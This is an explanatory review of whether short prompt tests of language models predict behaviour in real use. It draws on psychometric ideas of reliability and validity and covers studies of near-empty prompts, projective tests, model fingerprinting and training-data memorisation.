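# Do short prompt tests of language models predict how they behave in real use?

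## What is a short prompt test, and what would make it valid?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. To describe how a model behaves, researchers often use a short prompt test. They give the model a few words or one sentence, with little or no context, and infer a tendency from the reply. The tendency might be to favor certain subjects, repeat a gender stereotype, be too cautious or invent facts.

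Developers publish results from short prompt tests. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) note in *Bias in Language Models* that Google and Anthropic both ran their models on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of brief questions about social groups, and that a lower score counted as progress over earlier versions. Such a score matters mainly for what it implies about deployment, meaning the use of a model by real people or in real systems, with all the context that brings. The evidence on whether scores predict behavior in deployment is patchy. No published study seems to compare the shortest prompts directly with logs of real conversations. Existing studies cover narrower questions, such as whether a short test gives similar results after rewording, or whether its results match those of a longer test of the same thing.

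### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the patterns of real text (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). To write a reply, the software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. It stops when a special end token comes up or the reply reaches a length limit.

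The draw has a setting called temperature. Suppose that after "The accountant closed" a model gives made-up probabilities of 0.6 to "his", 0.3 to "her" and 0.1 to "the". At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. The probability of "his" rises to 0.78 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.47 at T = 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so "his" comes up every time. A researcher who counts replies would therefore report a 60% tendency toward "his" at temperature 1 and 100% at temperature 0, from the same model and prompt. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, points out that temperature 0 gives almost perfect repeatability but may also be the setting least like ordinary use. Many systems add a cutoff called top-p. A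 value of 0.9 limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

If the developer exposes them, a researcher can read the probabilities of one-word answers directly instead of sampling. In an earlier version of their paper, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) observe that generating many completions and counting the words gives the same figures in the long run. This holds at temperature 1 with no cutoff. But with a true probability of 0.6, an estimate from 100 completions still has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The probability of a longer reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before, but nobody can list all the possible replies, so researchers have to sample some and classify them.

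To build a chat model, developers first train a base model, which only continues text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that human raters prefer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) starts from the expectation that when a prompt leaves the topic open, a base model's topics will vary widely, because many continuations are plausible, while a post-trained model will be more opinionated. In one experiment, the researchers forced the reply to begin with a ready-made opening on a specific topic. In the post-trained model, the rest of the reply was less predictable when this opening followed an open prompt than when it followed a prompt on that topic. In the base model, the pattern reversed. This fits the paper's reading that a post-trained model has in effect committed to a topic before the reply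 begins, so an opening on another topic disrupts it.

A chat model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. A chat template, a fixed set of markers, wraps each message and identifies the speaker. The sequence usually starts with a system prompt, a text that the operator of a product places before whatever users type, for example with instructions on tone. The conversation history follows, made up of all the earlier messages and replies that still fit into the context window, the limited span of tokens the model can take in. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) illustrates how much the template alone can change a model's response. When Kwon and Zou wrapped the sentence "Let's think step by step." in a standard template, models often replied with a short question about what the user would like to think through. Without the template, the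 models continued the same words as if they were the beginning of a document.

In a real conversation, the user's latest message may be a small part of what the model processes. A short test leaves out or holds constant nearly everything else.

### Four kinds of short test

The simplest kind of short prompt test uses a near-empty prompt, which names no topic or task. Kwon and Zou used prompts such as the single word "Actually," and recorded what subject each model wrote about.

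In a sentence completion test, the model finishes a phrase. The bias test that Lum and colleagues examine uses the prompt "accountant is" and compares the total probability of a list of male next words ("he", "his", "boy") with that of a matching female list.

A questionnaire item comes from an inventory that psychologists wrote for people. The researcher gives the model a statement such as "I am an extrovert" and asks it to rate its agreement, say from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score is usually the average rating over several items.

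An isolated factual question is one asked with no conversation around it, such as "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" The researcher records whether the answer is right (1869), wrong, or an admission of not knowing, and calculates an error rate over many such questions.

These tests differ in how closely the behaviour they measure resembles anything a user would see. Psychologists have long distinguished tests that are samples of the behaviour of interest from tests that are only signs of it; Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, credit the distinction to Goodenough. The factual question is close to a sample, since people do type such questions into chat assistants. Hardly anyone asks an assistant to finish "accountant is", so that result is interesting only for what it might be a sign of, and the same is true of the extrovert item. Near-empty prompts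 are harder to classify, because people do send one-word messages, but Kwon and Zou left off the chat template, which ordinary chat products use.

### What "predicts behaviour" can mean

Someone who claims that a test predicts behaviour may mean that the behaviour will occur in deployment at all, that it will occur at a certain rate, that it will rise or fall when one model replaces another, or that models will rank in deployment as they rank on the test. The table gives invented rates of needless refusal, which means declining a harmless request. Model A2 replaces A1, and B2 replaces B1.

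| Model | Real use | Test P | Test Q | Test R | Test S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1% | 20% | 30% | 2% | 0% |
| A2 | 2% | 30% | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| B1 | 8% | 70% | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| B2 | 6% | 60% | 10% | 8% | 0% |

Test P ranks the four models correctly and shows that refusals rise from A1 to A2 and fall from B1 to B2, but its rates are about nine to twenty times too high. Test Q also gets the direction of both changes right, but it shows developer B's models refusing less than developer A's, when in real use they refuse more. Test R's rates are all within two points of the real ones, and it separates the two developers, but it gets the direction of both changes wrong. Test S does not detect the behaviour at all.

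A short test can also miss a behaviour by chance. If the behaviour appears in 1% of replies to the test prompts, a test of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it. If it appears in one in 10,000 replies, the chance is 99%, and a popular assistant produces 10,000 replies very quickly.

Which kind of success matters depends on the decision. A company choosing between the four models could use Test P, but an engineer who has to estimate how many users will get a refusal tomorrow could not, and would do better with Test R.

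Experimental psychologists found the same split in human subjects. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, note that this effect replicated in every attempt in one large multi-laboratory project. They then gave seven such well-established tasks to volunteers twice, about three weeks apart, to see whether the tasks ranked people in the same order both times. They concluded that robust tasks of this kind do not produce reliable individual differences. An effect replicates well partly because nearly everyone shows it to a similar degree, which leaves little difference between people to measure.

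Hedge and colleagues define reliability as the variance between individuals divided by the sum of that variance, the error variance and the variance between sessions. The same formula can be applied to language models by treating each model as an individual and omitting the session term. If different models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and repeated runs of one model have a standard deviation of 5, reliability is 100/125, or 0.80. If the models are more alike, with a standard deviation of 3 points between them, the same variation between runs gives 9/34, or about 0.26. A prompt that draws the same stereotype from every model is therefore good evidence that the stereotype occurs but a poor way to find the least biased model.

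### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement's results are when a researcher repeats it or uses equivalent items. Lin distinguishes three forms, all of which apply to language models. Test-retest reliability is agreement between runs of the same prompt at different times. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between different wordings with the same meaning. Internal consistency is agreement among items meant to measure the same thing, and researchers have seen models fail at it by endorsing both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Common benchmarks for established human tests are reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90. Lin judges that many current measurements of language models fall well below that under realistic conditions.

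A highly reliable score can still be meaningless. In Lin's example, a clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time.

The terms for what else a test needs date from the 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl, who both took part, explained the result. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a criterion, which is the behaviour the tester cares about. To check it, testers give the test, later measure the criterion in the same subjects, and compute the correlation. The behaviour on the test need not matter in itself. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. For language models, the criterion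 is behaviour in real or realistic use, and on this view even a prompt as odd as "accountant is" is acceptable in principle.

Often the tester also wants to claim that the score measures a property, such as caution or gender bias. This property is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. But if someone proposes that X measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations, for example that X measures academic ambition. A correlation of 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale would support the anxiety explanation, and negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims would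 count against ambition.

Developers need constructs even if they only want to forecast how a model will behave. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar argument about counsellors, who have to forecast behaviour in new situations where nobody has measured the correlation with a given test. A counsellor can do this only by relying on what psychologists know in general about a construct such as anxiety. Developers of general-purpose language models have the same problem, because people constantly find new uses for the models and nobody can run a validation study for each one.

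The criterion may itself be faulty. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a psychiatrist's rating of a patient's rigidity, which depends on what the psychiatrist happened to notice. Conversation logs have the same weakness, because a person or another model must decide which replies count as failures such as needless refusals.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) combined the separate kinds of validity into one and argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. On this account, there are two main threats to validity. A test may underrepresent the construct it is meant to measure, as a test of caution would if every item were about medicine. Or the scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, as they would if a model refused whenever the word "kill" appeared, even in a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.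 A single short prompt can have both faults at once.

Messick also used the psychologist Egon Brunswik's idea of ecological sampling, which means choosing test tasks according to what people actually do in the domain. Ecological validity, a related term, is the degree to which a test result holds in the settings where the behaviour matters. A test can have high predictive validity but low ecological validity. Test P in the table predicts the ranking of the models perfectly, so its predictive validity for that purpose is excellent, but its 70% refusal rate for model B1 is far from the model's refusal rate in real use.

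In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) turn these ideas into a procedure for AI that starts from the claim. Their running example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Inferring that it can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra is a fairly small step, and a correlation between the two accuracies would support it. Inferring that it has human-expert mathematical reasoning is a much larger step, because reasoning is a construct and needs a different sort of evidence. Claims based on "accountant is" can be graded in the same way. It is a plain measurement that the model assigns more probability to male words after this phrase. The prediction that its stories about accountants will mostly have male heroes is a claim about a criterion, and someone has to generate stories and compare them with the probabilities. The conclusion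 that the model has a gender bias is a claim about a construct, and the phrase supports it only together with a good deal of other evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues urge people not to discard a test when the largest claim fails, since narrower claims may still hold.

Lin's framework adds a second tradition, causal inference, hence the name "dual validity". This tradition concerns whether a change in the output came from what the researcher changed. If someone compares two prompts at different temperatures, it is hard to know whether the prompt or the temperature produced the difference. Lin also warns against treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants. This matters a lot for prediction across models, where each model is a single data point however many replies it generates. Lum and colleagues compared nine models, a typical number for such work. With nine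 data points, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.87. A null result from so few models is therefore weak evidence that the test is useless, and a strong-looking correlation may be luck.

### How noise hides a real relationship

Reliability and predictive validity are connected by a formula that goes back to Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*:

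observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

Unreliable measurement tends to make an observed correlation weaker than the true one, an effect psychologists call attenuation. Suppose a short test of flattery has a true correlation of 0.80, across models, with flattery in real conversations. The test has a reliability of 0.50 because rewording the prompts shifts the scores. The measure of flattery in real conversations has a reliability of 0.72 because the people who label them disagree about what counts as flattery. The product of the two reliabilities is 0.36, its square root is 0.60, and the expected observed correlation is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. Most readers would call a test with that correlation a middling predictor, though the underlying relationship is strong.

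Lin calculates that a test with a reliability of 0.40 cannot have a correlation above √0.40, about 0.63, even with a perfectly measured criterion.

By the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of a lengthened test, four times as many equivalent prompts would raise the flattery test's reliability from 0.50 to 0.80, and the expected correlation from 0.48 to 0.61. Even with unlimited prompts, the expected correlation would reach only 0.68, because the labellers would still disagree.

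Dividing the observed correlation by the square root recovers the true correlation in the flattery example (0.48/0.60 = 0.80), but this correction is unstable with real samples. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ran from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

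The formula also assumes that the errors are accidental. *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data* (Spearman, 1910) describes critics who accepted the mathematics for truly accidental errors but doubted that errors in psychology were accidental. There is more reason for this doubt with language models. A model that favours whichever answer is labelled "A" will do so on every repeat, so the repeats agree and the reliability looks high, even though part of the score comes from the page layout. Repeating the test in the same format cannot reveal this. A correlation also does not depend on the overall level of the scores, so these calculations cannot show whether a test gets the frequency of a behaviour right.

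### The case for short tests

One reason to use short prompts as well as realistic conversations is that they take little effort to set up, which let Kwon and Zou collect 256,000 replies from sixteen models. Researchers can also raise reliability by adding more of them, as the flattery example showed. Messick writes that in educational testing, elaborate performance tasks take so long that an examiner can fit in only a few, which cover too little of the domain to support a general conclusion. For the same reason, a thousand one-line questions on varied subjects may well give a more trustworthy picture of a model's caution than ten long conversations.

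Short tests are also easy to share and repeat. Anyone can run the same forty sentences on next year's model. Kearns notes that most benchmarks are public, so other people can reproduce and check the results. Kearns also argues that combining many separate measurements of one ability should give a better estimate than any one of them. This works only to the extent that the measurements don't share a fault. Real conversation logs are mostly private, and they differ between products. If one assistant's users are mainly programmers and another's are mainly schoolchildren, a difference in how often the two assistants refuse may come from the users. A short test removes this confounder by giving every model the same prompts.

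Kwon and Zou argue that prompts with a definite topic or task constrain a model's output so strongly that some tendencies never appear. Lum and colleagues criticise short bias tests but still expect standard benchmarks to remain useful, partly because complicated prompts require extra skill at judging language and can hide what a model can do.

At least one short test has done well against a criterion. Lin describes an inventory, adapted from a psychological association test, that measures whether a model leans positive or negative across 5,000 neutral words. Its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models then generated. Because researchers had requested that text, the result supports a link between a short test and longer writing but doesn't show whether the test predicts behavior in deployment. It is still evidence against any general claim that short tests cannot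 predict.

The weakest part of the case is probably the idea that a short prompt is free of context. Lin recounts a study in which researchers told a model that a product cost $8 instead of $5 and asked whether a customer would buy it. The model filled in the rest of the market to match the new price, including competitors' prices and past prices, and as a result, demand at first rose with price. When a prompt leaves out the circumstances, the model supplies some from its training, and the researcher usually cannot see which.

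## What do near-empty prompts bring out of a model?

A near-empty prompt names no topic, so any topic in the reply seems to come from the model itself. The main study that relies on this idea is by Kwon and Zou (February 2026), who call what they measured "top-of-mind" behaviour.

They wrote 36 prompts, six in each of six styles. The styles are conversational openers ("Actually," or "Anyway,"), phrases that people use to make a model reason ("Let's break this down."), vague statements ("I want to explore something."), vague questions ("Shall we think about something?"), openings from academic prose ("This study analyzes") and bare punctuation marks.

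Kwon and Zou ran these prompts on sixteen models from four families: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama, DeepSeek, and Alibaba's Qwen. Anyone can download these models, so no provider's hidden system prompt could influence the replies. For each of a model's 16,000 texts, the software picked one prompt at random and fed it to the model without a chat template. The model wrote up to 4,096 tokens at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. A labelling model, GPT-OSS-120B, sorted the texts by category, such as mathematics, and subcategory, such as topology. Kwon and Zou dropped the 3.8% of texts it could not classify.

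The remaining texts range from archaeology to finance, and 123 categories contain at least 50 texts each. Programming and mathematics are among the five most common categories for every family, but the proportions differ a lot between families.

| Family | Models | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
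| DeepSeek | 2 | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen | 7 | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama | 5 | lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% |

The GPT-OSS total combines 27.1% programming and 24.6% mathematics. Llama's texts lean towards literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect that its training data contained many exams. Within programming, GPT-OSS's texts are mostly about designing algorithms, while Llama and Qwen favour basic Python and DeepSeek favours Fortran, an old scientific language. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the difficulty ratings in the last column. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the texts instead, the gaps between families shrank, though GPT-OSS still leaned towards advanced material.

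The models got stuck in a loop in 6.8% of cases. Kwon and Zou counted a text as repetitive if a phrase of at least ten characters appeared five or more times in a row and the repeats filled at least 5% of the text. Qwen did this in 10.3% of its texts and DeepSeek in 1.9%. GPT-OSS mostly repeated formatting marks for computer code. Some of the loops contained what looked like contact details for real people. Most of the links were dead or invented, but one Llama text included links to a personal Facebook account and a personal Instagram account, and both worked when Kwon and Zou tried them in January 2026.

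### How stable the topic preferences are

To check that the results did not depend on a few odd prompts, Kwon and Zou split the 36 prompts at random into two halves, with three prompts of every style in each, and compared the topics that the halves produced. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Call the two topic distributions P and Q, and their average M = (P + Q)/2. Then

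JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all topics. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no topic in common. Over ten random splits and four families, the mean was 0.064, which Kwon and Zou take as evidence that the findings are robust.

That number is less reassuring than it looks, because even large differences in topics can produce a divergence close to zero. If one half of the prompts gave 65% programming and 35% literature, and the other half gave the reverse, the divergence would be only 0.066. The actual shifts were less dramatic, since the main topics came out much the same in both halves, but many small shifts across a hundred categories can add up. For the GPT-OSS family, the average divergence between halves of the prompts was 0.075. Kwon and Zou report a similarity of 0.94 between GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B,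 which is a divergence of 0.06. Switching to a supposedly equivalent set of prompts therefore changed the topics at least as much as switching to a related model one-sixth the size, although each half contains fewer texts, which raises the divergence a little. The topic percentages are reliable enough to describe a family, but probably not to compare two related models.

The split also can't show whether the style of prompt matters, because both halves contain the same mix of styles. When Kwon and Zou looked at the styles separately, mathematics and programming were among the most common topics following conversational openers, reasoning phrases and punctuation, whereas academic openings led more often to medicine and biology. An academic opening such as "The findings demonstrate" has no topic, but it strongly suggests a research abstract. GPT-OSS's 27.1% for programming is an average over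 six styles that the researchers chose and weighted equally. In an invented example, if programming made up 32% of texts in five styles and 2% in the academic style, the average would be 27%, but it would fall to 17% if half of all prompts were academic.

Labelling adds further noise. Kwon and Zou compared GPT-OSS-120B's labels with those from a Claude and a Gemini model on a sample of 32,768 texts. Any two labellers agreed on 72% to 75% of the texts, and all three agreed on 63%. People checked only about 200 labels, and only roughly. All three labellers put more than half of GPT-OSS's texts under programming or mathematics, so that contrast is reliable even though a GPT-OSS model was labelling its own family's output. Smaller gaps, like the one between Qwen and Llama on religion, may not be reliable.

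Kwon and Zou also tested how much a single text reveals about its source. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a simple statistical classifier on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the right family in 80.4% of cases. Always guessing Qwen would be right about 44% of the time, because seven of the sixteen models belong to that family. The classifier identified the right model in 49.6% of cases, compared with about 6% for random guessing. In most of its mistakes, it confused models that differ only in size.

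### What changes when the chat template comes back

Near-empty prompts bring out real and fairly consistent topic preferences in models, but it is much less clear that these preferences have anything to do with how the models behave in use. When a near-empty prompt goes through the chat template, as users' messages do, models often just ask what the user wants, so the preference may never appear.

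The template also changes replies to prompts that do have a topic. Kwon and Zou had fourteen models write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with and without the template. Most of the metaphors written with the template compared time to a river or a weaver, while those written without it also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. Kwon and Zou see a similar effect in *The Price of Format* (2025), in which Yun, An and colleagues removed the template in stages to find out which part of it reduces variety. They tested the full template, a version with meaningless placeholders instead of the special markers, a version with only plain speaker labels, and the bare instruction.

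A post-trained model's next-token predictions are also much less uncertain inside its chat template. *From Simulation to Enaction* measures this uncertainty as entropy, where a value of H corresponds to a choice among e^H equally likely tokens. For one Llama model, the median entropy was 0.02 (about one token) on its own chat replies and 1.74 (nearly six) on ordinary web text without a template. The two cases differ in who wrote the text as well as in format, but further tests in the paper found that the template and the model's own authorship each lower entropy separately.

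The narrowing extends to topics. In the same paper, the researchers wrote eight prompts that leave the subject open, such as one asking the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. They sampled 50 replies to each from a post-trained model and from its base version. For all eight prompts, the post-trained model's most common subject came up more often than the base model's, and the post-trained model named fewer subjects overall. The prompts were simple, and the models were well behind the current best. Still, if the pattern is general, a test without the template is likely to overstate the variety that users see, and a model's most common subjects may be different with the template.

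Together AI's company summary of the study, *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), presents the method as a way to see what a model has learned before alignment and prompting take over. The claim about alignment is doubtful, because all sixteen models had already gone through post-training, and leaving off the template does not undo it. Polite stock phrases such as "let me know" appear in more than a quarter of the repetitive texts from both Qwen and GPT-OSS, which looks like a trace of assistant training. The prompts probably bring out a mixture of the original training text and the later assistant training, in unknown proportions.

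Kwon and Zou advise against assuming that a model writes most about what it knows best. Fewer than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's texts are about law, the lowest share of any model family, yet Kwon and Zou note that its scores on legal benchmarks are not necessarily worse than those of other models. The fact that a model rarely writes about a subject is therefore poor evidence that it knows little about it. Kwon and Zou did not calculate a correlation between preference and skill, which would have meant little with only four families.

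Kwon and Zou did not compare the topics with anything the models do for users. It is hard to choose a suitable comparison, because in real use people mostly decide what the conversation is about. A model's preference for programming could perhaps show up where a user leaves room for it, such as in the examples the model picks to explain an idea, but nobody seems to have checked. Together AI describes the method as an addition to standard benchmarks, not a replacement for them.

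### The comparison with inkblots

Psychologists have argued for most of a century about a similar method, the projective test, in which a person tries to make sense of something ambiguous. In the Rorschach test, people say what they see in ten symmetrical inkblots. In the Thematic Apperception Test, they make up stories about pictures of unclear social situations. In other projective tests, they complete sentences.

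Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb (2000) explain the reasoning behind projective tests in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*. If a picture plainly shows a dog, nearly everyone will say "dog", and the answer reveals nothing about the speaker. If the picture is ambiguous, differences between answers have to come from the people. Laboratory studies have given little support to Freud's idea that people unconsciously attribute their own faults to others, but the tests need only the weaker and fairly uncontroversial premise that personality and experience affect how people interpret ambiguous things. Supporters hope that the tests get past conscious defences. *Can the Rorschach be Administered Remotely?* explains that they also value the tests for showing what people typically do rather than the best they can do. Kwon and Zou make a similar argument, with the chat template in place of the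 defences.

Many things about a person can affect an answer. Someone may see a bat in an inkblot because of a hidden fear or because they saw one on television last night. Each interpretation therefore needs its own evidence, and Lilienfeld and colleagues concluded that most of the scores in use lacked it, though they found support for a small number from the Rorschach and the picture-story test. They also found that published studies reported markedly larger effects than unpublished ones. Woike and McAdams, in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, replied that the review was slanted, especially in its treatment of picture stories.

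The evidence has since become more favourable to parts of the Rorschach. Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *The validity of individual Rorschach variables*, reviewed the published research on 65 scores. On average, the scores correlated 0.27 with outside criteria such as psychiatric diagnoses and 0.08 with people's descriptions of themselves. Thirty scores had good or excellent support, 10 had modest support, and 25 had little or no support or no relevant studies. The best-supported scores mostly measured thinking and perception.

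In *A Second Look at the Validity of Widely Used Rorschach Indices* (2015), Wood, Garb and colleagues, who had long criticised the test, accepted the results for thinking and perception. They then reanalysed four of the strongest scores for emotion and other personal characteristics, adding unpublished dissertations. Two scores held up numerically, but the correlation for a score based on shading, supposedly a sign of distress, fell from 0.37 to 0.09, and the one for mentions of anatomy and X-rays, supposedly a sign of worry about the body, fell from 0.33 to 0.07. Mihura's group disputed the reanalysis in *Standards, accuracy, and questions of bias in Rorschach meta-analyses* and pointed out that the critics had dropped their call for a moratorium on using the test.

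The inkblot scores that both sides accept are close to being samples of what they measure. One of them is a count of odd or illogical speech while the person describes the blots. It is used as an indicator of disordered thinking, and such speech is itself an instance of disordered thinking. Responses to shading, by contrast, are read as a sign of distress but are not an instance of it. If this difference explains why the accepted scores do better, near-empty prompts should be most useful when the reply itself contains what the tester wants to measure.

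Lilienfeld and colleagues also point out that researchers often validate a test on two groups of equal size, one with a condition and one without, which can make the test look more reliable than it would be where the condition is rare. Suppose a test flags 80% of people who have the condition and 20% of those who don't. In an evenly split sample, 80% of the people it flags have the condition. If only 2% of the population has it, that figure drops to about 7.5%, because there are far more healthy people to flag by mistake. A near-empty prompt that separates models with a known fault from models without it could likewise produce mostly false alarms when used to screen for a rare fault.

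### Projective tests on models

Two groups gave models projective tests in 2026. Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026), in *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, showed seven of the test's original pictures to fifteen models that can process images and collected 63 stories from each. Four models scored the stories from 1 to 7 on eight scales developed for human patients. On 90 stories that experts had already rated, the four models' scores correlated 0.60 to 0.68 with the experts' ratings.

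The models' stories scored above 6 on average for understanding why people act as they do. They scored lowest, between about 4.9 and 5.5, on handling aggression, self-esteem and moral commitment. Dzega and colleagues suggest that models avoid hostile material because of their training or because they detect a psychological test, but acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from an inability to write such stories. GPT-5 had the highest overall score (6.7) and an older Llama model the lowest (5.1). The paper describes a consistent rise with newer and larger models, but there are exceptions, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring above Claude Sonnet 4. The general rise suggests that the test partly measures skill at writing stories. Dzega and colleagues did not compare the scores with any behaviour outside the test.

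*GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked its results against known traits, but these belonged to people the model was told to play, not to the model itself. The model played each person from a written profile and responded to new inkblots, pictures and unfinished sentences. Other models then inferred the person's traits from the replies. Fifteen profiles were of anime characters with known personality ratings, and another fifteen were labelled with four levels of depression and suicide risk. Ordinary questionnaires did better than this projective method on personality. On depression, the questionnaire got 2 of the 15 levels right, while the projective method got 3, 6 or 6, depending on which model interpreted the replies. Random guessing would get about 4.

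The projective method had one advantage. When Wang and colleagues told the model it was in a confidential counselling session, 88% of the changes in the questionnaire's results on suicidal thoughts were towards the healthier end, while the projective results showed no such consistent shift. But the projective results were very unstable. For depression, agreement between the results with and without such a framing was slightly below chance with all three interpreting models, compared with about 0.77 for the questionnaire, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues blame the small sample, but a small sample would not by itself lower the figure, only make it less precise. At best, the results show that an assigned role can sometimes be recognised in the stories a model tells, but they don't show what an assistant without an assigned role is like.

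### Identifying a model

Near-empty prompts are better for telling models apart, because a reply can be distinctive without meaning anything. This helps customers who suspect that an online service is giving them a different model from the one they pay for.

Short prompts that set an arbitrary task work even better for this purpose. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked 51 models to list 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 on instinct. Models are bad at picking numbers randomly, and each has its own habits, such as favourite numbers and typical jumps from one number to the next. A classifier trained on these habits identified the model from one list in 92.7% of cases, and from four lists in 97.1%. Always guessing the most common model in the data would be right about 13% of the time. Meng and colleagues also describe FLIPS, a method that uses sequences of two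 symbols. It identified the model from a single reply in fewer than 70% of cases, but it had to choose among 237 versions and configurations of models.

In these closed-set tests, the right answer was always a model that the classifier had seen in training, but a real service could be running one it had not seen. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) shows that a fingerprinting method can perform much worse outside its original sample. It fingerprinted services by the number of tokens each one counted in a given prompt, which depends on how the service splits and wraps text. The method was perfect during development. On pairs of services held back for a final test, with the thresholds fixed in advance, it could give a verdict on only half. Among those, it detected only half of the true matches.

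A fingerprint can still help predict behaviour indirectly, because a customer who learns which model is behind a service can look up what others have found about it. The number habits themselves do not predict whether the model flatters its users or refuses harmless requests.

### Finding memorised and private text

Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which can include copyrighted or personal material. When a near-empty prompt produces such a passage, the reply is itself an instance of the problem. Kwon and Zou's working links are an example, although they could not check the models' training data to see where the links came from.

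Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) avoided this problem in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* by using three base models whose complete training data is public. They compared several kinds of prompt: an empty prompt, a single common word, everyday sentences, sentences resembling the training data, and the first 50 tokens of actual training documents. The last is a standard attack for extracting memorised text. They drew 10,000 replies for each kind and searched the training data for matches. One of their measures is near-verbatim recall, the average share of a matching training document that the reply reproduces almost word for word.

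With no prompt at all, recall was as high as under the attack, or higher, in three of the four combinations of model and training data. For OLMo 3, the largest model, it was 0.025 with no prompt and 0.009 under the attack. With ordinary sentences, recall was far lower: the attack produced between 4 and 57 times as much. Barmina and colleagues express such comparisons as a propensity score,

propensity = recall without the attack / (recall without the attack + recall under the attack)

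which is 0.5 when the two are equal. OLMo 3 with no prompt scores about 0.74. The ordinary sentences score between roughly 0.02 and 0.20.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether near-empty prompts predict what happens with fuller ones, and they did not predict rates. In those three combinations, using the empty prompt to estimate recall under ordinary sentences would have given at least four times the actual rate. The ordinary sentences were not real user messages, so the error for deployment is unknown. Most of the text produced without a prompt was fairly harmless, mainly software licences, code and templates that occur many times in the training data. The empty prompt does work for finding out whether a model has memorised anything, and writing it requires no knowledge of the training data.

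*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that adding the chat template substantially lowered measured memorisation in every model tested. The template puts a marker for the assistant's turn between the beginning of a training document and its continuation, where the original text had none. A privacy auditor who tests only with the template may therefore miss memorised text, but testing only without it will probably overestimate how often chat users see such text.

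A template with no message in it can bring out a different kind of memorised material. Developers introduce the template only during post-training, so *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) hypothesised that the template's opening markers alone would lead a model to produce text from that stage. The paper sampled many such replies and searched the post-training data for the closest match to each. The replies seemed to come from the same source as the data. The method requires control over the template, which providers of closed models do not normally give users.

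## How much do results depend on the wording and format?

Test results often depend on the chat template, the wording of the question, the punctuation, and the order and labels of any answer options, though none of these should matter. Sometimes each rewording gives a different score, which a researcher who tries a few wordings will notice. In other cases the scores hold steady because the model is responding to the format and hardly at all to the question, so repeating the test makes a wrong result look more trustworthy.

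### Scores that scatter

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's output caused by wording or formatting that should not matter. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that it can be large. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and accuracy moved by as much as 76 points, as Messing (2026) notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and found that the ranking of 20 models depended on the wording, according to the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

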